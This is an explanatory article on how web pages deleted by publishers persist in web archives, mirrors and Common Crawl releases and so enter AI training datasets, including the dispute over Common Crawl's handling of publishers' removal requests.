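# Content deleted at its source but preserved by archives in AI training data

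## What happens to a web page after it is deleted

Deleting a web page removes it from the publisher's server, but anyone who copied it while it was online still has the copy. Web archives, republishing sites and companies that gather text for artificial intelligence make these copies, mostly with crawlers, which are programs that visit pages automatically. A deleted page can therefore stay readable on another website for years. Its text can also end up in the data companies use to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

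A page's source is the website that first published it and later deleted it. A capture is one stored copy of the page as it stood at one moment. The largest public collection of captures is the Wayback Machine, which the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has run since 1996. The Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025) announced that the collection had passed a trillion pages in October 2025. Edwards (2026), who manages the organisation's infrastructure, put the daily intake at 800 million pages.

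A deleted page may not survive in an archive. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's study, according to an analysis cited in the Internet Archive's guidance on blocking by publishers. That figure covers only the Wayback Machine, not the bulk collections that developers use to build training data.

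### Where copies survive

A copy can survive in five places:

- A web archive stores captures and shows them to the public. A mirror is a site that republishes another site's content under its own address, with or without permission.
- A crawl archive is a bulk release of captures for download. The best known come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a new release roughly every month in a file format built for software and not for browsing.
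- A derived dataset is a training dataset that someone has made by filtering a crawl archive, usually keeping the text and discarding the layout. C4 and FineWeb are examples.
- A developer's private copy sits on the servers of a company that trains models. The company may have downloaded a public dataset, bought data or run its own crawler, and outsiders cannot inspect the result.
- Model weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. They contain no list of pages, yet a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, an ability known as memorisation.

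Text affects a language model's weights through pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, which assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point. A training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the word that actually followed more probable. Once training ends, the developer can run the model without the text. Much of the training text comes from web pages. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) puts Common Crawl's share of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, at 60%.

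In an invented case, a local newspaper reports on its website in 2018 that police have arrested a man for breaking into a shop, and publishes his name. Prosecutors drop the charges in 2019. The report stays online, near the top of the search results for his name, until the paper deletes it in 2022. By then a web archive has captured the page, two mirrors have copied it, and several crawl archives contain it. In 2024 a company trains a model on a dataset that includes the text.

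The newspaper controls none of these copies, and they don't change when it updates the article. A 2018 capture of an article about an arrest would not mention that the charges were dropped, even if the newspaper added that a year later.

### Kinds of removal

People use "removal" for several acts that different parties carry out on different copies.

| Kind of removal | Who acts | What changes | What stays |
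|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion at the source | The publisher | The page on the original site | Every copy that others have made |
| Delisting | A search engine | The link in its search results | The page itself, and every copy |
| Takedown | The host of the content, after a request or legal notice | The content on that host | Copies on other hosts |
| Erasure | An organisation that must delete personal data under data protection law, chiefly Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The data in that organisation's own systems | Copies that other organisations hold, until they act too |
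| Opt-out | The site's owner | Later visits by crawlers that comply, or later use for AI training | Captures from earlier visits |

Delisting is the most familiar of these in Europe. In 2014 Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who had found an old newspaper notice about himself through Google, won a case at the EU's Court of Justice that required Google to remove such results on request. Google processed 3,231,694 requests over the next five years, according to a count cited by Zhang and colleagues, and news sites were among the most frequent targets.

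Publishers can produce a similar effect by asking search engines to leave a page out. Poynter (2016), the website of an American journalism institute, described this as a compromise for old arrest stories and judged it to be, in practice, three-quarters of the way to unpublishing. That estimate is about human readers, who mostly arrive through a search. A crawler gathering training text can follow links from elsewhere on the site, so a story that Google no longer shows may still enter new crawl archives. If the invented newspaper had done this in 2022, it would have kept the story out of some employers' searches for the man but left the page open to every later crawl.

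### How robots.txt works

A site that wants to refuse crawlers usually does so with robots.txt, a plain text file at its top level. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made it a formal internet standard.

Before a crawler fetches pages, it downloads the site's robots.txt file and looks for a group of rules under its own name. If there is none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers. Each rule allows or disallows addresses that begin with a given path, and if two rules conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer matching path. A site owner can ask Common Crawl's crawler to stay away from the whole site by writing `User-agent: CCBot` followed by `Disallow: /`. If no rule applies or the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch the page. A crawler may keep a saved copy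 of the rules, normally for no more than 24 hours.

The file is a request. The standard says its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises sites that need real protection to use passwords or similar measures.

This procedure happens only at the time of a visit, so a capture already in an archive never goes through it again. If the invented newspaper blocks all AI crawlers in 2023, the rule does not affect captures from 2018 to 2022 or the two mirrors, which have their own robots.txt files. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records the same difficulty from a 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies. When someone copies content to another site, the preferences do not move with it unless somebody transfers them. Some participants also worried that an opt-out system favours whatever developers collected first, because text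 written before its authors had heard of language models carries no opt-out.

Publishers can embed an opt-out from AI training in hidden fields in a web page's file. Software often strips these fields, and plain text has nowhere to put them. Many derived datasets consist of plain text, so the opt-out tends to be lost when a page is turned into training data. In March 2026 the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommended thirteen techniques for stating an opt-out, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* argues that opt-outs work only for web domains that the rights holder controls.

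Someone who holds old captures can filter them retroactively, by checking them against sites' current robots.txt files and discarding any pages those files now disallow, but the robots.txt standard doesn't require this.

### Why publishers delete pages, and why others keep them

Many pages vanish because a site closes or changes its addresses. When a news story is removed deliberately, it is more often because someone in the story asked. In the typical case at American newspapers, according to Poynter, someone was arrested, prosecutors later dropped the charges, and the person cannot find a job, much as in the invented example. Papers report many arrests but follow few of them to court. The *Boston Globe* conceded in Nieman Reports that it lacks the staff to follow every case to its conclusion.

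Several newsrooms now have formal programmes for reviewing requests to hide or change old stories. Cleveland.com began one in 2018, and the *Boston Globe* and Maine's *Bangor Daily News* followed in 2021. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Into Oblivion* (2021) reported that the *Globe* had considered about 75 requests by that September and had acted on about half, often by hiding the story from search engines or removing the name. One request came from a man the paper had named about ten years earlier for allegedly kicking the door of a cash machine. Prosecutors had dropped the charges. In another Boston case, a tenant nearly lost an apartment after a prospective landlord searched for the tenant's name and found a newspaper story about an offence that no longer appeared on the official record.

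These programmes reach fewer copies than their names suggest. Deborah Dwyer, a researcher who studies what she calls unpublishing, asked editors at her former newspaper what they meant by having "taken down" a story. Often the story remained in a searchable PDF of the printed page, in outside apps and in LexisNexis, a commercial news database. Removing a name quickly does not help much either. In December 2025 several national news organisations rushed to remove the name of a man whom police had held and then released after a shooting at Brown University. BirminghamWatch's *Newsrooms Decide Some Personal Shames Shouldn't Last Forever* (2025) describes his case as probably hopeless, because archives and social media had already spread his name.

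Against all this stands the interest in an accurate public record. A column in the Los Angeles Times' *Some newspapers are deleting old crime stories to give people fresh starts* (2021) argued that papers should nearly always correct or update an old story and leave it in place. For a reader of the live page that is a good answer, and it keeps history intact. It does nothing for someone who meets the 2018 text in a capture. EFF_PLACEHOLDER

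The European Court of Human Rights weighed the two interests in *Hurbain v. Belgium*. In 1994 the Belgian daily *Le Soir* named a doctor who had caused a fatal car crash. A court convicted him in 2000, and he obtained formal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the paper put its archive online, where a search for his name brought up the article. Belgian courts ordered the paper to replace his name with X, and the European Court upheld that order by 12 votes to 5 (Tomlinson 2023). It told national courts to consider the nature of the information, the time that has passed, any continuing interest in the story, the person's prominence and conduct, the harm, how easily people can reach the article, and the effect on press freedom.

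The judges were wary of going further. They held, in a judgment published on the legal database BAILII, that press archives should as a rule remain "authentic, reliable and complete". They accepted replacing the doctor's name with the letter X partly because readers could still find the original article in print. The compromise therefore depended on a surviving copy that took effort to search. A capture in a bulk dataset also survives, but software can process the whole collection, so that effort no longer protects the person named.

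### What counts as deleted

The disagreements above concern whether a page should go. Computer scientists have found that it is also hard to define when something has gone. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, proposed a strict test with tools from cryptography. It compares two worlds. In the real world a user gives data to a collector and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world the user never sends anything. The collector passes if nobody can tell the two worlds apart afterwards, whether by examining the collector's memory or by examining what everyone else has seen. In symbols:

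$$\left|\Pr[D(s_R, v_R)=1]-\Pr[D(s_I, v_I)=1]\right|\le \varepsilon(\lambda)$$

Here *s* is the state of the collector's memory and *v* is what the rest of the world has seen, in the real world (*R*) and the ideal one (*I*). *D* is any test for telling the real and ideal worlds apart, and ε is an error that becomes negligible as the security parameter λ grows and is zero for perfect deletion.

Erasing a file may not be enough to pass this test, since a gap in the memory can reveal that a file of a certain size was once there. The collector must also deal with whatever it has computed from the data, including a trained model. Garg and colleagues note that this goes beyond the GDPR, which they read as requiring a company to delete the data but not what it has derived from it. The collector must also never show the data to outsiders, because it could not then make them forget it.

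That last condition rules out anyone whose business is publishing. In the framework, the person asking for deletion is assumed to have supplied the data, so in the invented case the newspaper fits best as the user and the operator of a crawl archive as the collector. If the operator deletes the arrest report from its files in 2023, it still fails the strict test because other people downloaded the release years ago. A narrower definition covers only the collector's own database and what the collector has computed from it, so the operator meets that definition once it has removed the report from both.

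Garg and colleagues offer a weaker standard, conditional deletion-compliance, for collectors that share data. The collector forwards each deletion request, and it complies as long as the recipients handle deletions properly themselves. If a copy turns up later, the fault lies with a recipient. This standard suits a small storage company that rents space from a larger one, but it is a poor fit for an open download, whose operator may not know who the recipients are. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) argued that the strict test excludes services that reveal some user information as part of their core function, and proposed a definition that more of them could meet. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) called for deletion that is both permanent and "deep", reaching everything that depends on the deleted item, and warned that existing systems might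 need to be rebuilt from scratch to provide it.

Garg and colleagues' definitions all assume an honest collector that wants to comply with a deletion request and needs to know whether it has. They do not give the person who made the request a way to check. In general, a collector cannot prove to that person that it has deleted the data, because a dishonest collector could always have kept a secret copy.

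## How web archives and mirror sites keep deleted pages

A Wayback Machine capture is usually the easiest copy of a deleted page to find, since anyone who knows the old address can open it in a browser. The Internet Archive considers requests to hide captures from the public, but it expects them to come from whoever ran the site, who is rarely the person named on the page.

### How the Wayback Machine makes and shows a capture

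A crawl begins with a list of web addresses. The crawler requests each one from the site's server, as a browser would, and saves the reply in a WARC file, a standard container that holds many captures one after another. It then fetches the page's images and style sheets so that the saved copy will display properly, and adds the page's links to its list, down to a preset depth. A separate index records each capture's address, the time of the visit and the capture's position in the WARC files.

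Broad crawls are slow, and one that the Internet Archive started in January 2015 finished in July 2016. The Archive also takes in captures from outside groups, including copies of Common Crawl's releases. Since 2013, its Save Page Now feature has let any visitor save a page immediately, so a page that was online for an hour can have a capture if one reader saved it.

When someone looks up an old address, the Wayback Machine finds it in its index and lists the captures by date. It reads the chosen capture from a WARC file and rewrites the links to point to archived pages instead of the live web. For each image, it uses the capture closest in time to the page's own, so parts of a page can come from different days. The archived page's address on web.archive.org contains a timestamp followed by the original address.

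When a publisher deletes a page, the crawler gets an error message on its next visit, and the older captures stay as they were.

### Who can have a capture excluded

Until 2017, a site owner could hide old captures in the Internet Archive by editing the site's robots.txt file. The Archive applied the current file to past captures as well as new visits, so a newspaper that disallowed the Archive's crawler also hid its previously archived pages from the public. The Wayback Machine still published instructions for doing this in 2015, according to The Intercept (2023).

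This retroactive filtering gave too much power to a domain's latest owner. When a site closed, a company could buy the expired domain, fill it with advertising and put up a robots.txt file that blocked crawlers, which also hid all the previous owner's archived pages. The Archive first stopped following robots.txt on US government and military sites. In April 2017 it extended the change to other sites and told owners to send exclusion requests by email.

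Robots.txt may still affect new visits by the Archive's crawler. Judis, a web developer, quotes help text from the Archive that lists the file among the reasons a site may be missing, and infers that the crawler follows it. Judis also links to a public list of about 3,800 excluded sites, a tiny number compared with a trillion captured pages.

People currently request removals from the Internet Archive by email, according to its page *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* In the email, they give the URLs of the pages, the period to exclude and the period during which they controlled the site or account. Staff review the request but promise no particular outcome. Copyright claims and requests about intimate images published without consent go through separate channels.

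The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form accepts any of three kinds of control: over the domain name, the site's hosting account, or the user account that posted the material. The requester must have had that control during the relevant period, and screenshots do not count as proof. In Secluded.Site's *Removing your site from the Wayback Machine (Keybase)* (2019), one site owner recommended putting a text file on the domain, which only someone with access to the site could do, and emailing the Archive a link to it.

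Being named on a page is typically not enough. The man in the invented case would have to persuade the newspaper to make the request for him, even though it has already agreed to delete the story. If the paper has closed, he would need to find whoever held its domain between 2018 and 2022. Each request covers one domain or user account, so the people who run the two mirrors would have to make their own requests for any captures of those sites.

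Some publishers use the exclusion procedure selectively. The Intercept found that certain *New York Times* stories were missing from the Wayback Machine and inferred that the paper had asked for their exclusion. It added that reputation management firms, which people hire to improve what others find about them online, know the procedure well.

Excluding a capture from the Wayback Machine probably hides it without destroying it. The Internet Archive's instructions don't make this clear, but a 2009 lawsuit between two software companies, Netbula and Chordiant, strongly suggests it. Netbula's robots.txt file had made its old pages vanish from the Wayback Machine, and Chordiant wanted them as evidence. The judge ordered Netbula to lift the block temporarily so that the pages would reappear, which could only work if the Archive still had them. A support thread at Archive-It, the Archive's subscription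 service for institutions, also suggests that captures are hidden rather than deleted. In the thread, *Suppressing some of the crawls for a seed*, a customer asked staff to remove captures of a health site whose address had passed to a new owner, and staff replied that the captures were "now suppressed".

According to The National Archives' *Removing content*, staff at the UK Government Web Archive withdraw public access to a page when they receive a removal request. A panel that meets every other month then either confirms the removal or makes the page public again.

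### archive.today

Archive.today, which also uses addresses such as archive.is and archive.ph, captures a page when a user pastes in its address. It stores both a working copy of the page and a screenshot, and users cannot delete a capture afterwards. The site ignores robots.txt, on the grounds that the software is acting for the person who requested the capture. According to its anonymous operator, the site had saved about 500 million pages by 2021.

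Removing a page from Archive.today depends on reaching the site's operator. In November 2025 AdGuard, which runs a service for blocking unwanted websites, passed on a complaint about child sexual abuse material, and the archive removed the material. A month earlier the site had published a subpoena in which the FBI demanded that Tucows, the Canadian company that registers the site's domain, provide the customer's name and billing address. The subpoena mentioned a criminal investigation but no specific crime, according to 404 Media's *FBI Tries to Unmask Owner of Infamous Archive.is Site*. heise online's article *Archive.today* noted at the time that nobody had verified the document.

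In January 2026, archive.today's CAPTCHA page, which tests whether a visitor is human, began making visitors' browsers send repeated requests to the blog of Jani Patokallio, who had investigated the site's ownership in 2023. English Wikipedia banned links to archive.today on 20 February 2026, citing this attack and evidence of tampering. Editors had found captures in which someone had replaced another person's name with Patokallio's. Wikipedia then had more than 695,000 links to the archive. Tampering is especially serious for a deleted page, because a reader can no longer compare the capture with the original.

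### Archives of what platforms delete

Some archives specialise in material that disappears from large platforms. Pushshift, which Jason Baumgartner started in 2015, collected Reddit posts and comments through Reddit's API, an interface that lets software request data. It usually copied posts and comments soon after they appeared, and it released the copies in monthly files. If someone deleted a comment a week later, Pushshift already had a copy. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023 and later restored it only for Reddit moderators, but people had already downloaded the older files.

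The message board 4chan automatically deletes old threads as new ones push them off each board, often within hours or days. Independent sites such as 4plebs and Desuarchive copy threads from selected boards while they are live and keep them searchable, so a remark someone expected to vanish soon can last for years.

Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, does similar work for computer code. It copies public repositories, the folders in which programmers keep a project, and the record of every past change. It gives each file an identifier computed from its contents and stores identical files only once. Deleting a repository from GitHub, the largest hosting site, does not delete the archived copy. Because the archive keeps the project's history, it may still contain a password that a programmer published by mistake and removed the next day.

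Other services collect only what people have deleted. *Forgetting the Forgotten with Lethe* (Minaei, Mondal and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2015 Politwoops had archived more than 1.1 million deleted tweets by 10,404 politicians, and that by August 2017 Uneddit offered more than 942 million deleted Reddit comments.

### How a watcher singles out deleted posts

Anyone who copies a platform twice can find deleted posts by listing those that appear in the first copy but not the second. Minaei and colleagues argue that deletion can therefore leave people worse off. A stalker who could not read everything on Twitter to find something sensitive can read the much smaller set of posts that users chose to withdraw. Similarly, someone with a full set of captures of a newspaper's site from 2021 could compare them with the live site in 2023 and get a list that included every captured story the paper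 had since unpublished.

Minaei and colleagues proposed a defence called Lethe, in which the platform itself hides posts at random and then brings them back. When a post disappears, the watcher can't tell whether its author deleted it or the platform has hidden it for a while. The cost is that posts are sometimes missing when readers want them. If a post is visible for an average time *U* and then hidden for an average time *D*, its availability is

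$$\text{availability}=\frac{U}{U+D}$$

Lethe conceals deletions by alternating each post between visible and hidden periods of random length, with no upper limit. A fixed schedule of nine hours visible and one hour hidden would give 90% availability, but it would expose deletions, because any post that disappeared partway through its nine hours or stayed missing for more than one hour must have been deleted. Lethe draws the visible periods from a geometric distribution, which makes a post equally likely to be hidden at every step however long it has been up, so the timing of its disappearance doesn't reveal whether it was deleted. It draws the hidden periods from a negative binomial distribution, under which a long absence is unusual but always possible.

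The watcher must then choose how long to wait before treating a missing post as deleted. The researchers measured how well this works by its precision, the share of flagged posts that really were deleted:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{deleted posts flagged}}{\text{all posts flagged}}$$

Using data from Twitter, they found that with 95% availability, a watcher who waited 90 days had a precision below 20%, meaning that more than four in five flagged posts still existed. Waiting 180 days raised the precision to 35%, but the platform could bring it back to 20% by reducing availability to 90%. Hiding posts had little effect on ordinary use, since more than 99% of users' interactions with posts could still take place even at 85% availability.

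Lethe works by wasting the watcher's time on false leads, so it offers less protection to someone the watcher has already picked out, as the authors acknowledge. A journalist going through one singer's old posts, for example, has few false leads to check. The deleted text also stays in the watcher's first snapshot. A company that trained a model on that snapshot would be using the post whether or not anyone worked out that its author had deleted it.

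### How archived copies reach training data

A developer can request captures directly from an archive. A general crawler can also reach them by following links, and it treats them as ordinary pages on web.archive.org. Many links lead to archives. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles that the Wayback Machine has preserved, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

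The newspaper's opt-out doesn't protect archived copies. A crawler that visits web.archive.org checks that domain's robots.txt file, and according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, neither AI scrapers nor the Internet Archive applies the original site's rules to archived copies. Retroactive filtering can fail for the same reason. If someone removes every page on the newspaper's domain from a dataset, a capture of the arrest report will remain because its address is on the Archive's domain. Mirrors and 4chan archives cause the same problem because they host copies at their own addresses.

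In April 2023, The Washington Post and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI examined the 15 million websites in C4, a dataset that Google had used to train T5 and Facebook had used to train LLaMA. The Next Web reports that the analysis found Internet Archive data in major training sets. Google had made C4 by filtering text from Common Crawl, so the Archive's captures in it must have come through a general crawler rather than Google's own requests to the Archive. About a third of the sites in C4 could not be categorised, mostly because they were no longer online. C4 still contained their text, which for most of these sites had not come from the Wayback Machine.

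C4 dates from 2019 and the models trained on it are long obsolete, so the analysis cannot show whether developers now use the Archive to get text that publishers have blocked elsewhere, as news organisations have come to fear.

### Publishers block the Internet Archive

Reddit acted in 2025, before most of the newspapers. It had begun selling access to its users' posts for AI training, and free copies in an archive undercut that business. A spokesperson said that Reddit knew of AI companies taking its data from the Wayback Machine, but did not name them.

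The *New York Times* followed at the end of 2025. It told Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, and it also disallowed one of them in robots.txt. In a hard block, the publisher's server refuses the crawler's requests, so the block doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. EFF, an American digital rights group, also described technical measures that went beyond robots.txt.

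The *Guardian* chose a narrower restriction after its server logs showed that the Archive visited often. It excluded itself from the Archive's APIs and filtered its articles out of the Wayback Machine's address search, but left its home and topic pages available. Robert Hahn, the *Guardian*'s head of business affairs, considered the API an obvious place for an AI company to collect articles in bulk. He thought the Wayback Machine was less risky because its data is less neatly structured. The *Baltimore Banner* said it blocked the Archive because it worried that chatbots would cite the wrong source for its reporting, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026).

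In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) reported that in May, 382 news sites, 342 of them local, disallowed at least one crawler linked to the Archive. They had counted 241 sites in January, about 80% of which belonged to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. Some of the increase may come from a wider search, since they added crawler names and checked sites outside their original database for the May count.

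The numbers also include blocks that don't work. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told the reporters it does not use the crawler ia_archiver-web.archive.org, which many publishers disallow. The reporters still counted those blocks as a sign of what publishers were trying to do. The Next Web cites another analysis, in which 23 major publications blocked ia_archiverbot, and describes that bot as the Archive's main crawler. Graham says the Wayback Machine does not use that one either.

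No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company scraped its work from the Wayback Machine. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the *Guardian* said it had documented no such case and was acting as a precaution. The Next Web quotes a *Times* spokesperson saying that AI companies were using the paper's archived content, but the quotation includes no example.

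Bulk downloading is better documented for another part of the Internet Archive, which holds text from scanned books and documents rather than captures of web pages. The Desk (2023) reported that in May 2023 someone used 64 machines rented from Amazon to request these text files at a rate of tens of thousands per second, which took the site down for about an hour. Graham attributed the traffic to an AI company, according to AlternativeTo's *Internet Archive overwhelmed by AI data harvesting company*.

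Graham called the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). The Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new scraping patterns. It also monitors bots with Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites. The Archive's terms allow use only for scholarship and research. These controls make it harder to copy the whole collection, but they would not stop someone from slowly collecting a few thousand captures, or a general crawler from picking up captures that other sites link to. I think the publishers' risk is real but unproven, and that blocking the Archive's crawler does little to reduce it.

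A crawler block only prevents new captures. To hide pages that are already archived, a site needs an exclusion, which some papers have also obtained. A search for the *Des Moines Register*, a USA Today Co. paper, returns a message that its address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine".

### What the blocks cost

Losing captures makes it harder to see when a publisher has changed a story. In 2016 the *New York Times* revised an article about Bernie Sanders after publication, changing its tone from praise to scepticism, and a blogger used the Wayback Machine to show the difference. The paper's public editor criticised the change.

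Publishers also close, and their websites often disappear too. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering parts of New York State with little local news, told petition organisers that the job depends on old articles from outlets that have closed. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, warned that future historians may find content farms and conspiracy sites from 2025 in the archive but not that year's best newspapers.

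Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, explained the publishers' position to Deck and Tameez. She said publishers care more about protecting their articles as profit margins shrink, and she sees the AI dispute as a continuation of their old argument with the Internet Archive over free access. EFF responds that publishers should fight AI companies in court and leave the archive alone. The *Times* is already suing OpenAI, but a crawler block takes effect immediately rather than after years in court.

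The Internet Archive is also helping newsrooms preserve their own work. In December 2025, it began working with Poynter and Investigative Reporters and Editors, a journalists' association, to train 33 outlets. The partners aim to reach 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). A newspaper with a good archive of its own could update an old arrest report to say that the charges were dropped, while saving the original for researchers.

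## How Common Crawl passes removed pages into training sets

The Wayback Machine shows captures one at a time, but a developer who wants training text can download billions at once from Common Crawl. Common Crawl says its October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes (about 408 trillion bytes) of uncompressed content. Old releases stay available, so a page that a newspaper deleted in 2022 is still in the files Common Crawl published before then.

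### What a monthly release contains

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visits addresses it has gathered mainly from links on other pages. It obeys robots.txt and collects only a sample of each site, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Whether a page appears in a given month's release is therefore partly luck, but a story that stays online for four years has many chances to be included.

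For the July 2026 release, CCBot ran from 7 to 25 July and captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.2 million registered domains. Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives the sizes of the files:

| Kind of file | What it contains | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | Each page as the server sent it, with details of the visit | 84.69 TiB |
| WAT | Details about each page, such as its title | 14.09 TiB |
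| WET | Plain text extracted from each page | 5.89 TiB |
| Index | The address of each capture and where to find it (two versions) | 0.22 and 0.20 TiB |

A Common Crawl release contains the text of a news story twice, in a WARC file and in a WET file. If the headline includes someone's name, a WAT file probably contains the name too.

The July release has 100,000 WARC files, with about 21,400 pages in each. Every capture is a separate record, which starts with a few lines of information followed by the page itself. Those lines give the page's address, the time of the visit, the length of the record and two digests, which are short codes computed from the content. A program can detect altered content because its digest no longer matches. Software can compress each record separately, according to Webrecorder, which develops web archiving tools.

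### Why hiding a page leaves its text in place

Like the Wayback Machine, Common Crawl has an index of its captures. Each row gives a page's address, the name of the WARC file that holds the capture, the byte at which the record starts and the record's length. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, keeps a copy of recent releases and lets users search the index without downloading the captures.

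Suppose CCBot captured the invented arrest report in 2019. The index row might give file number 225, a starting position of 300,000,000 bytes and a length of 40,000 bytes. Someone who looks up the newspaper's address gets these numbers and can download just those 40,000 bytes.

If Common Crawl deletes the row from the index, the 40,000 bytes remain in file 225, because the index is a separate set of files and changing it does not alter the WARC files. The same search now returns no captures, so the newspaper could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the report is gone.

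A developer building a training dataset would not notice the missing index row. Common Crawl lists all the files in each release, and anyone can download every file and read it from the first record to the last. The software doesn't need the index for this, so it collects the arrest report along with everything else.

The missing index row is also easy to restore. Software can extract the opening lines of WARC records and store them separately as an index, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. Anyone who did this for a full release could compare the result with Common Crawl's index and list the pages Common Crawl had hidden. The same kind of comparison could identify deleted Twitter posts.

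The opposite happened by accident in the June 2017 release. One WARC file and the matching WET file are missing, but the index still lists the pages they contained, according to Common Crawl's *Missing WARC File*. A search for one of those pages returns the location of the missing file.

### From crawl archive to training dataset

Few developers train a model on an unprocessed release, because much of the web is spam, menus and repeated text. Most first make a derived dataset or download an existing one. The maker of a dataset chooses one or more releases, takes the plain text from the WET files or extracts it from the WARC files, and discards pages that are in unwanted languages or of poor quality. Most makers also remove duplicates.

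One quality filter keeps pages that resemble a reference collection of good writing, which some developers have assembled from links that Reddit users upvoted. Another drops any page containing a word from a list of obscenities and insults. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* criticises both for doing little about bias in the remaining pages.

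These filters test a page's text and do not check whether the page has been deleted. A short, grammatical news report about a burglary would probably pass both, even if the newspaper had since withdrawn it. A forum post that its author was happy to leave online might fail because it is full of insults. A deleted page can also appear in one dataset but not in another made from the same release.

Common Crawl has published releases regularly since 2013, and some datasets, including FineWeb, combine many of them. The company in the invented case could therefore train a model in 2024 on a report that disappeared from the newspaper's site in 2022. If CCBot captured the report in several months, a dataset that combines those months starts with several copies of it, although removing duplicates should reduce the number.

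More than 50 training datasets are derived from Common Crawl, and the best known are C4, FineWeb and DCLM. People have downloaded them tens of millions of times from Hugging Face and elsewhere, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Common Crawl hosts several of them, including one made for Nvidia. If it removed a page from a release, it would still have to check these datasets separately.

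### The first removal requests

The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove articles it had already collected. When the newspaper sued OpenAI that December, it said Common Crawl contained at least 16 million records from its websites. By then it believed the removal had succeeded. Charlie Stadtlander, a spokesperson, had told Business Insider in November that the *Times* was pleased Common Crawl had complied.

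The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders in Denmark, made a similar request in July 2024. Common Crawl's lawyer replied in December that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Common Crawl told other publishers who kept writing to it that the removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who had searched the archive itself instead of relying on the index. According to PPC Land, Reisner found many articles from the *Times*, the Danish publishers and others still in the files. The storage system records when each file last changed, and none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl has published many releases since then, so this presumably refers to changes made after a file was published.

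The articles Reisner found are better evidence than the dates alone, which would not show whether Common Crawl had deleted whole files. Together, the articles and dates make it very hard to believe that Common Crawl had removed half of the Danish content from its files.

Reisner also tested the search page on Common Crawl's website, the only way to search the archive without technical skills. A search for nytimes.com in any release from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those releases contained *Times* articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced the same false result for some releases. Most belonged to publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *The Atlantic*. At least one publisher had used the search page to check on its removal request and concluded that its articles were gone.

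When Reisner told the *Times* what remained in Common Crawl's archives, Stadtlander said the paper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the *Times*'s content and was working to delete the rest.

### Common Crawl's answer

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied on the day the investigation appeared. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied lying to publishers. He wrote that Common Crawl can't edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity", so it responds to removal requests by filtering the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and making them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. He called this standard practice in large web archives.

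The reply confirms most of what Reisner found. If Common Crawl doesn't edit published files and only hides them from its own search tools, a publisher that asks for removal gets only an altered index and a promise about future crawls. Skrenta argued that a "no captures" result isn't deceptive because the search page was never meant to confirm removals. That defence is weak because Common Crawl had deliberately hidden the web addresses of publishers who were waiting for confirmation.

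It also does not explain the percentages. The lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance that Common Crawl was removing content from "the data archive", but Skrenta told Reisner that nobody can delete anything from the files. If so, it is unclear what Common Crawl had removed half of. It may have been counting hidden index rows. Reisner asked where the figures came from, and Skrenta did not answer. In the published reply, Skrenta said only that nobody at Common Crawl had claimed the work was "instantaneous or complete".

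Skrenta's reply doesn't mention 2016. The finding about unchanged files comes from *The Atlantic*, but a separate PPC Land article presents it as part of Common Crawl's statement, along with an explanation from the foundation. This makes it look as though Common Crawl had admitted removing nothing for nine years.

### What the opt-out registry does

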